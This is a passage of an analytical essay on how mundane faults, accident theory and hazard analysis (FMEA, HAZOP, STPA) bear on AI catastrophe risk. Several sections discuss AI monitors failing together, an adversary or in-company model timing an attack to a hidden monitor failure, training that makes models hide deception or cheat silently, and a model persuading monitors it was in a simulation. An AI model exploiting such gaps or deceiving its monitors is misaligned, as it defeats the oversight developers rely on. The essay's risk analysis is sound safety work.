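Kelly and colleagues also tested people working with pen and paper, who averaged 90.8% on the first question of each family. The best models made fewer mistakes than that on a single try. The researchers didn't test people on repeated attempts or on the variants, so the study can't show whether replacing a human checker with a model would make checking more consistent.

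Neither study measures how much harm an error causes. In the software repairs, a failed test is scored the same whether the faulty code misplaces a button or erases customer records, and a miscounted mug is scored the same as a misread warning sign. But a thousand erratic errors that a user corrects in seconds could matter less than one consistent error in a monitor. To compare erratic accidents with consistent schemes, researchers would need to know how often each kind of error occurs in systems with real permissions, and how much damage each does before someone stops it.

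## Can mundane faults add up to a catastrophe?

There is little data on the harm that AI errors do, so the dispute about mundane faults rests heavily on theory, much of it from studies of accidents in other industries.

### Normal accidents

Normal accident theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its design and its operators. People therefore add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and together get past the safeguards.

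Perrow thinks this happens in systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means the parts affect one another in ways people did not plan and cannot easily see. Tight coupling means trouble in one part quickly reaches others, leaving people little chance to pause or find a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When it breaks, nobody can stop the water, but the cause is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone else can teach the class. A nuclear plant has both properties. Three Mile Island involved four failures, three of which had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow calls this a system accident, and he considers it "normal" because the system makes it possible, even if it is rare.

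AI systems are complex in Perrow's sense, because developers understand them poorly and see them mostly through indirect measurements. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also treats AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems, prone to rare but large cascades. AI systems vary in how tightly coupled they are. Anthropic was able to discard three days of training and resume from an earlier copy of a model, whereas a nuclear plant's operators can't restore a reactor to an earlier state. An agent that can change a live database within seconds leaves much less slack for correcting mistakes.

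The theory supports mundane faults as a route to catastrophe more than it supports idiosyncratic paths. Perrow says that system accidents are far rarer than accidents in which one component fails, which people could prevent. The Challenger, Chernobyl, Exxon Valdez and Bhopal disasters all happened after he had worked out the theory, and he classes none of them as a system accident. In each case, designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

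The harm a mistake does can still depend on coincidence. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people because a large volume of toxic gas escaped, the wind carried it toward people living nearby, and they had no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as bad, but the other conditions were missing each time. Perrow concludes that it is very hard to have a catastrophe. That is a fair reading, but 17 releases is a small sample. If each had a 5% chance of becoming another Bhopal, there would still be about a 42% chance that none of them did.

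Perrow also describes a case in which the more alarming version of the theory proved wrong. Before 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would make other computers fail too. Repairs prevented much of the trouble, and the failures that occurred stayed isolated, so the world turned out to be less tightly coupled than Perrow and others had thought. However, people knew in advance when this trigger would come and were watching for it.

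The main reply from engineers is that accidents in such systems are not inevitable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that extra safeguards can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, because tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. But Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considers only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. Removing permissions that an AI agent does not need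 is a change of this kind, because it leaves fewer things to go wrong without adding an alarm that could itself fail.

### Getting used to a fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster, gave one explanation for why people fail to avoid the mistakes that can lead to disasters. She called it the normalization of deviance. An organisation breaks one of its own safety norms, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the practice becomes the new norm.

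Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) retell the Challenger case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. For years before the 1986 launch, engineers recorded erosion in the O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's boosters, and each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned that the cold could make the seals fail. By then, these engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe, and NASA went ahead.

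Boeing's 737 MAX followed a similar course. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in rare conditions, then gradually gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions at AI developers, which compete to release models quickly and treat a clean record as evidence of safety. Warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide on a release. Developers also write, run and enforce most of their own tests, much as Boeing did. An organisation can therefore complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards an accident.

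The evidence for this is thin, as Barkett and colleagues admit. Departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies fit the theory, but they also fit companies that are learning as they go. One way to tell the difference would be to check whether policy revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. Barkett and colleagues leave this test to future work.

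They also chose three organisations that had disasters, because investigators had documented those disasters thoroughly. These cases cannot show how many organisations drift for decades without a disaster. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations in general. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B without checking whether other plants had both and ran safely.

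### Damage that accumulates

A catastrophe could also build up across society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

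Little of this is mundane. Manipulation, crime and surveillance cause most of the weakening, and an attack triggers the catastrophe. Ordinary errors come in late, when small faults in AI systems worsen in the chaos and spread to hospitals and communications. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also point out that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on cyberattackers and other hostile actors. They consider accumulating harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

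One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a local crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the failure to recover as a separate step that needs its own evidence. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some could probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

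Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, also doubts that one event will be to blame if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess", a combination of many factors. (The phrase here describes the state of the world, not the behaviour of a model as in the hot mess theory.) He compares this to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

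In Barak's example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories that make them and to national security uses. China responds with a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

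This story is plausible, but most of its steps are political decisions. A wrong setting could contribute to several of them, for instance by letting a secret model act in the outside world and start rumours about its powers, but the story could happen without one. Barak also describes the hot mess as a catch-all category. It covers every bad combination that the narrower categories leave out, so it can more easily be the most likely. Barak gives no probabilities for any of the categories.

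*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes a scenario that requires an AI system with bad aims, but not a brilliant one. In it, systems slightly better than human experts develop a virus with the help of human sympathisers. The work is slow and partly public, and a competent society would stop it. But in this scenario, the people who care have no power, and those with power are busy or have heard that the concern is overblown.

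One commenter on the post replied that without runaway self-improvement, a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely. A smaller disaster might wreck the chip factories and research laboratories that AI depends on, and so stop the process that caused it. This is a good argument about extinction, but not about catastrophe in the sense used here, because a disaster large enough to close the world's chip factories would far exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. In this scenario too, someone else does the damage that carelessness made possible.

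### The case for stylised models

A defender of stylised threat models can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a strong, simple mechanism is the right thing to plan for.

Once somebody finds and fixes a wrong setting, it usually stays fixed, whereas an attacker who is blocked looks for another way in. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. They direct this argument at fears of misaligned AI, but it works better against mundane faults, because a misaligned AI might deliberately behave well during a test, which a coding error can't do.

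The argument depends on people noticing the fault early, but the essay that makes it includes a counterexample. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it could partly rely on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Even when people notice a fault, they may not fix it, as happened with the shuttle's O-rings.

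Another argument for planning around a capable adversary is that the same defences should also stop accidents. A network secure enough to contain a skilled hacker will also keep a model from reaching outside systems by mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about deliberate dangers, arguing that stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity protect against both human misuse and misaligned AI.

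This is convincing for barriers, but less so for safeguards that look for bad intentions. A monitor trained to spot plotting may not flag a helpful agent that is about to delete the wrong database. Some accidents don't involve a broken part. Dulac and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this kind of safety engineering to AI and criticises approaches that confuse making a system safe with making it work better.

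A defence against one danger can also make another worse. Restricting powerful models to laboratories and governments is a natural response to terrorism, but Barak warns that these closed settings offer more opportunities for silent failures than a product that millions of people use and outsiders can examine.

Stylised models can also save a great deal of work, because many paths lead to the same outcome. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder does not have to predict every cause of sinking in order to provide lifeboats. A tested backup of a database is likewise useful whether an attacker, a scheming model or a tired engineer deletes the original. This argument is very strong for safeguards that act at the end of a path. The details of the path matter, however, when the cause of the accident can also disable the safeguard. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil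 pressure in all three engines because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to each of them without O-rings. Someone had surely planned for engine failure, and having three engines was the protection against it, but that category was too general to show that the same maintenance job could disable all three.

Finally, adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. A threat model full of stories as specific as the candle at Browns Ferry would be long and nearly useless as a forecast. But this rule only compares a story with a less detailed version of itself. It cannot rank mundane faults against scheming, since a takeover scenario with ten steps is also full of details. The rule favours categories with few details, and "a wrong setting switches off the monitor" has about as few as "a model deceives its monitor".

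### Faults in the safeguards

An intermediate view is that mundane faults matter mainly because they disable the safeguards against a stronger threat. The deaths are then caused by the attacker or misaligned model that a wrong setting lets through, rather than by the setting itself.

The arithmetic of shared causes is the best argument for this view. Suppose that a developer has three safeguards against a dangerous action by a model, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a bad update to software they all use. With $q$ for the chance that one safeguard fails and $\beta$ for the shared fraction, the chance that all three fail is

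$$P = \beta q + \big[(1-\beta)q\big]^3 = 0.0005 + 0.00000086 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

The shared cause makes the combined failure about 500 times more likely, even though each safeguard is as reliable as before. Almost all of the risk now comes from the first term, so halving the shared fraction would halve the risk. Adding a fourth safeguard that depends on the same software would leave the risk at about one in 2,000. To reduce the first term to one in a million, the developer would have to cut the shared fraction from 5% to 0.01%.

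So even a threat model that describes only a scheming AI can be badly wrong if it ignores mundane faults. A model that multiplies the safeguards' failure rates as though they were independent will underestimate the risk from the scheming AI itself. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has published such a figure for AI safeguards.

Barak gives a reason for optimism about AI monitors that check other AI systems. Current models fail by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it too eagerly, and Barak sees no sign that they covertly work towards an unrelated goal. Such models would not conspire with each other, so adding monitors should catch more failures. But monitors can fail together without conspiring. The monitors that would have accepted Claude Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation were all persuaded by the same text.

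A shared cause is most dangerous when nobody can see that it has caused a failure. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) explains why. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extreme risks from AI, and was written by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in the normal course of work, from hidden ones, which they do not. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. In a refinery, a valve that should cut off the fuel when a furnace malfunctions can stay stuck open for a long time without causing trouble. When the furnace does malfunction, what should have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire.

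How long a hidden failure lasts depends on how often somebody tests for it. Suppose a monitor breaks about once in ten years. If the failure is obvious and engineers repair it within a day, the monitor is down about 0.03% of the time. If the failure is hidden and engineers test the monitor once a year, each failure lasts about six months on average, so the monitor is down roughly 5% of the time. Weekly tests would cut this to about 0.1%.

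These percentages apply to accidents, which happen at random times, but an adversary who can tell when the monitor is broken can choose to attack then. The chance that such a monitor breaks at least once in ten years is about 63%, and a patient attacker needs only one breakdown. Weekly tests would not prevent the breakdown, but they would usually leave the attacker a few days to notice it instead of several months. Exploiting a broken monitor is the clearest way in which a mundane fault and a capable adversary are more dangerous together than separately. It requires the adversary to find out about the fault, which is more plausible for a model working inside the company than for an outsider.

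The MIRI essay warns that AI training can also turn visible failures into hidden ones. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them when it has an incentive to. Training the model to pass those tests could make it better at hiding deception. Something similar happened in Google's small training run, where pressure on a model's reasoning led to more silent cheating.

The essay's author thinks human extinction from superintelligent AI is very likely, so the essay does not offer hidden failures as an alternative to the stylised danger. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, connects the two in a similar way for society as a whole. Unemployment, disinformation and repeated emergencies could use up a government's capacity to respond. An AI system would then need less ability to take over than in a healthy society, and would run less risk in trying. Bales presents this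 as a possibility worth exploring, not as the most likely future.

The middle position has a limit, because a broken safeguard matters only for ordinary accidents if no attacker or misaligned model ever tests it. Someone who thinks scheming AI is very unlikely should therefore worry less about a broken monitor meant to detect scheming, and more about faults that can do harm by themselves.

### What the answer depends on

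Much of the disagreement disappears once people say how bad an outcome they mean. The software on the 737 MAX was not AI in the modern sense, but it acted automatically on one faulty sensor and caused almost seven times as many deaths as the threshold for a catastrophe used here. An AI system with similar authority could plainly cause as many deaths. To argue that mundane faults could lead to extinction, one also has to explain why nobody would recover. People can learn from a failure only if they can recover from it. After the Challenger and 737 MAX disasters, investigators worked out what had happened and recommended reforms. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to do this.

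Slow change gives engineers time to repair faults, but it also gives organisations time to get used to them. In a very fast transition, there might be little time for either, and a fault already present in a safeguard would probably stay there. Bales assumes that change will be slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Part of their evidence is that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. That was before companies widely used agents that work for hours without supervision, so it is weak evidence about the present.

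The harm a single fault can do also depends on how many things are connected to it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure, they may fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect a large number of them. People can loosen these connections. After the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. But a safeguard added only after the first failure is much less useful if that failure is catastrophic.

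Competence may be the hardest of these premises to settle. Some researchers point to "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations understand their technology almost completely and can usually delay a landing if something looks wrong. A company training a new kind of AI model under competitive pressure has neither advantage. One participant in the discussion of *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* thinks different expectations of competence explain much of the disagreement about AI risk. Optimists describe methods that could make AI safe, while pessimists may agree the methods could work but doubt the people in charge will use them properly.

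AI developers have one advantage over NASA and Boeing because they employ many people who study and publish on exactly these dangers. Barkett and colleagues accept this, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation's structure stays the same. They concede that this claim is easier to assert than to verify.

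## Hazard analysis methods that search for unplanned paths

A developer who knows that mundane faults can disable safeguards still has to work out which settings to check. Engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power look for such faults with hazard analysis, a step-by-step search for the ways a system could cause harm. The best-known methods start the search in different places.

Suppose a company trains a new version of an AI model every week with an automated pipeline. Paid graders score sample answers, and a training program adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. A test program then runs safety tests, and a release program publishes the model if it passes. The pipeline has two latent faults. A code change has reversed the sign of the grades, as at OpenAI in 2019, and the test program loads last week's model instead of this week's.

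Either fault alone would probably do little harm. The tests should catch a model trained on reversed grades, and testing the wrong version hardly matters as long as each version resembles the last. If both faults occur, a badly trained model gets released because it appears to have passed its tests.

### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of the system's parts or steps and what each is supposed to do. For every item, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. In the usual scoring, described in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), the analyst rates each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it is likely to happen and how hard it is to detect. The analyst multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with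 the highest numbers first.

Analysts would probably list both faults in the pipeline but score them too low, because they consider one failure at a time. Suppose the reversed grade gets 9 for severity, 3 for frequency, and only 2 for detection, since the safety tests should catch it. Its number is then 54. An analyst who knew the tests were running on the wrong model would give it 10 for detection, and the number would be 270.

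Multiplying the marks also hides important differences. A rare disaster with marks of 10, 1 and 5 gets the same number as a frequent nuisance with marks of 1, 10 and 5.

### Starting from the flows

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from a diagram of what flows where. According to Rausand (2005), the chemical company ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963, and the first guide appeared in 1977. A team takes one part of the process at a time, notes what should happen there, and combines a property such as flow or pressure with a guide word such as "no", "more", "reverse" or "late". For "reverse flow", for example, the team asks what could push a liquid backwards through a pipe. The team produces a table of possible deviations, their causes and consequences, and the actions needed. The University of Idaho's *HAZOP*, a textbook chapter, says the method is meant to stimulate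 the participants' imagination.

In the pipeline, the flows are answers, grades and copies of the model. Applying "reverse" to the grades immediately identifies the sign error. Applying "late" to the copy sent to the test program identifies a case where the program tests last week's model because this week's has not arrived. Applying "no" to the grades identifies a training run without grades, which the software might treat as a run where every answer scored zero.

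HAZOP teams also use the guide words "as well as" for something extra in a flow. These words fit Anthropic's leak, in which the text that reached the reward code included a model's reasoning as well as its answers. The guide word "more" fits Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 when applied to the company's list of features. Such matches are easy to make after a failure, when people know which flow and guide word to choose. A team working in advance on 30 flows, with four properties of each and eight guide words, would have to check 960 combinations.

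### Starting from the decisions

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the commands that keep a system safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because software seldom breaks the way a pump does. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that software usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

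*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the steps. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a program, a person or a department. It issues commands, called control actions, and uses feedback to update its model of what it controls. For software, that model may be just a stored variable.

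For each command, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could arise and write requirements to prevent it.

In the pipeline, the command "release" is unsafe if nobody has tested the model being released. This could happen if, for example, the release program looks up the latest test result and treats it as belonging to the latest model. To prevent this, each test result can include the identity of the model tested, and the release program can check that it matches the model being released. This check would work whatever made the test program load the wrong file.

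The reversed grade shows up less directly, as a command to adjust the model in a way that makes badly graded answers more likely. The diagram also shows that the engineers can stop the run but don't see the answers, which go to graders who can't stop it. A list of parts could easily miss this problem. OpenAI's raters and researchers were in much the same position in 2019.

| Fault | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
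|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed grade | Training step reads grades wrongly | "Reverse" applied to grades | Adjustment favours badly graded answers |
| Test on the wrong version | Test program loads the wrong file | "Late" applied to the model copy | Release of an untested model |
| Graders unable to stop the run | Easily missed, since no part has failed | Easily missed, since there is no flow to examine | "Stop" not given when needed |

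### Adding probabilities

None of these methods gives the probability of an accident. Probabilistic risk assessment does, by combining failure rates through event trees and fault trees, as WASH-1400 did for reactors. Suppose that the grades are reversed in one training run in 1,000, the test program loads the wrong version one time in 100, and a test of the right version misses a badly trained model one time in 50. If these events are independent, the chance that a given run releases a model trained on reversed grades is

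$$0.001 \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02) \approx 0.00003$$

or about one in 34,000. Loading the wrong version accounts for about a third of this, so a version check would help less than a perfect safety test. A company could use that comparison to decide what to fix first, if it had real failure rates. The total covers only this one path, and adding others depends on somebody having found them.

### Comparisons on the same system

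In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. They found the methods about equally easy to use. The experiment counted requirements, so a method could score well with a long list even if the extra items would not have prevented an accident.

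Other comparisons give mixed results. Teikari's (2014) review of methods for nuclear control systems reports that, in some systems, STPA has found faults that the older methods had missed. Sulaman and colleagues got similar results from FMEA and STPA when they analysed a car's forward collision avoidance system. Leveson complains that published comparisons with HAZOP often match experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners. Such comparisons may understate how well STPA can work, but most AI developers would also be beginners.

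The comparison that Leveson considers the most scientific involved a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for how a gas supply valve should behave during a shutdown, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. Experienced STPA analysts later studied the same system without knowing about the fire, using only the general design information available before the plant opened. Both teams found ordinary physical faults such as a blocked valve. The researchers concluded that the two analyses differed mainly in what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered.

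Keeping the STPA team unaware of the fire was good practice, but the choice of plant still favoured STPA, because HAZOP had already failed there. A plant where HAZOP had prevented the fire would have had no incident to study. Researchers could compare the methods more fairly by inserting known faults into several systems and giving those systems to teams using each method. This would be easier with software than with a fertiliser plant, since they can copy a training pipeline and reverse a sign in the copy without endangering anyone.

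### Whether separate teams find the same hazards

Britain's Ministry of Defence paid two contractors to design the same piece of vehicle-mounted equipment, which let researchers compare their lists of hazards. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, report that both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Halfway through, one had listed 45 hazards for the basic system and the other 33, but only 22 appeared on both lists. Each list left out a simple hazard, excessive vibration in one case and poor ventilation in the other.

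The overlap gives a way to estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Biologists use the same calculation to count animals, by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. If the teams find $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards, with $N_{12}$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}} = \frac{45 \times 33}{22} = 67.5$$

The contractors had found 56 different hazards between them, so about 11 or 12 were still missing. By the end of the phase, one had 40 hazards and the other had 41, with 35 in common. The estimated total was then about 47, only one more than the 46 they had found.

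That estimate is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. These teams followed the same safety standard and used similar methods, so they could easily miss the same hazards, especially idiosyncratic ones. Two groups of AI researchers who had read the same papers would have this problem too. The method also counts hazards without weighing them, so it can't give a value for $u$, the probability of a catastrophe by an unlisted path. But a small overlap between two teams' lists would be good evidence that neither list is close to complete.

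The contractors also disagreed about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two others, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Some of the disagreement came from differences between the two designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials. Still, disagreements as large as those two would greatly change the order of a list ranked by risk priority number.

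Caseley and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Suokas, in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

### Applications to machine learning

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the development of a text-to-image system. They examined the stage where engineers filter the training data, and found 22 possible failures with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical standards might send its filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use them. This fault is mundane, and a review of the finished model might miss it.

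The same person led both analyses and could carry ideas from one to the other, so the comparison is less reliable than the matching totals make it seem. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they call the work a proof of concept.

*From Silos to Systems* extends STPA to three kinds of AI: a warning system for blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues found that the same steps worked for all three, with adjustments for models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. These studies show that people can use the method to find plausible hazards in AI systems, but not that using it reduces accidents.

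People using a method that can find mundane faults will not necessarily look for them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates seven hazard analysis techniques with AI examples, and in all but one, the harm comes from a malicious user or an AI system outside human control. The FMEA example is a model that learns to deceive the people training it. The STPA example is a release pipeline much like the one above, but an attacker tricks an automated filter into approving instructions for a pathogen, and the only ordinary failure is a delayed human override.

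### Risk assessment adapted to AI

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why the risk assessment methods used for reactors are hard to apply to AI. Engineers can usually list the ways a reactor part might fail, but a general-purpose model can do many things nobody has thought of.

Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal, led by Anna Katariina Wisakanto, that tries to cover the possibilities systematically. Assessors work through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the model to possible harms and backwards from harms to the model, and give each risk a broad level instead of an exact probability. They consider dangers from incompetence as well as from competence, which leaves room for mundane failures. Jackson and colleagues,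 who include Wisakanto herself, call the approach "robust and defensible".

Two other proposals, both about deliberate attacks, estimate probabilities more directly. In one, experts estimate the chance of each step in an attack, with and without help from AI, and a computer simulation combines the estimates. The other judges whether a threat has crossed an agreed threshold by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on other events. The paper itself covers catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, so its list of open problems is mostly about stylised threats.

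Several of these problems apply equally to mundane faults. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, partly because modeling the dependencies takes so much work. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 inputs has 45. Workshop participants also thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk. A company can use a lower bound to compare two repairs, but not to show that an AI model is safe enough to release.

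Jackson and colleagues see validation as one of the least developed parts of the field, since the catastrophes being modeled have not happened. They suggest testing parts of a risk model, for example with controlled trials of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Parts of a path that begins with a mundane fault should be easier to test. A company can measure how often its safety tests catch a deliberately spoiled AI model, and replace the one in 50 in the pipeline calculation with a measured figure.

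### Cost, imagination and change

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), 30 people who worked on the ethical and social risks of machine learning at six companies gave their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. They liked the methods' structure but doubted their companies would adopt them. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Another participant had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which an STPA analyst needs at the start. The interviewees had heard only about five minutes of explanation of each method, so their remarks are better evidence about company culture than about the methods.

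The time these methods take varies a great deal with the size of the system. In the text-to-image study, each analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops beforehand. The two defence contractors each spent about 350 hours on their first list of hazards and related safety documents.

Long lists also create work for the people who have to act on them. STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities, so its users need another way to prioritise hazards. FMEA ranks failure modes, but the ranking depends on scores that two competent teams may assign very differently. The HAZOP study of the fertiliser plant produced 436 actions, but the most important one was not among them.

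All the methods depend partly on imagination. Guide words help, much as naming a cause in a fault tree makes people less likely to neglect it, but analysts can apply them only to the flows in the diagram. In STPA, analysts first draw a boundary around the things they can control. Rismani and colleagues compare this to a roofing company, which can put a fence on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's. Anthropic's open test network resulted from a misunderstanding with a supplier. An analyst who drew the boundary around Anthropic's own computers would have left the network out, however carefully they examined everything inside.

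The system can also change after the analysis. Leveson describes a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers restarting a reactor warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two substances reacted and produced gas. An automatic protective system, working as designed, then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure burst the reactor.

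Leveson's remedy is to write down the assumptions behind an analysis and watch for changes that could make them false. Similarly, participants in the AI workshop generally thought that an analysis should be updated after a substantive change, such as a much more capable model, and not only on a fixed schedule. In the weekly pipeline, one such assumption is that the test program loads the newest model. Engineers would need to recheck this assumption whenever they changed how the company stores its models. That is much less work than repeating the whole analysis every week, but it protects only against changes that affect assumptions somebody wrote down.

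Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that a systematic method makes it easier to hand parts of the analysis to language models and reduces the burden on experts. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when language models replace experts in estimating the risks of similar models. The danger seems smaller when a model applies the guide word "reverse" to every flow in a diagram, because engineers can check each suggestion against the code, although this won't reveal suggestions the model leaves out.

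### What AI developers have published

AI companies have published little about using these methods. Mylius found in 2025 that none of the leading companies described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. Mylius suggested using STPA alongside capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, or using it to check what those measures cover. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods but doesn't define the term. Google researchers helped write both the text-to-image study and the interview study, so at least one developer has had staff who know FMEA and STPA well.

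Companies may do more hazard analysis than they publish. Publishing a complete analysis would show attackers where the safeguards are weak, and participants in the 2026 workshop favoured giving the details of risk models only to trusted technical bodies. But secrecy is a poor reason to publish nothing, because a company could say which method it used, which systems the analysis covered, how many hours it took and how many of the resulting actions had been completed, without revealing any faults.

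## Correcting a threat model with incidents and near misses

A hazard analysis records what its writers thought could go wrong. Once the system is running, faults and near misses show what they overlooked or dismissed as too unlikely. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has had a programme that uses this kind of evidence to check its risk models since 1979. The reviewers of WASH-1400 had recommended it in 1978.

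### How close an event came to an accident

The programme's analysts enter a real event into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. They model whatever failed during the event as failed, but give whatever worked some chance of failing, because it might not work next time.

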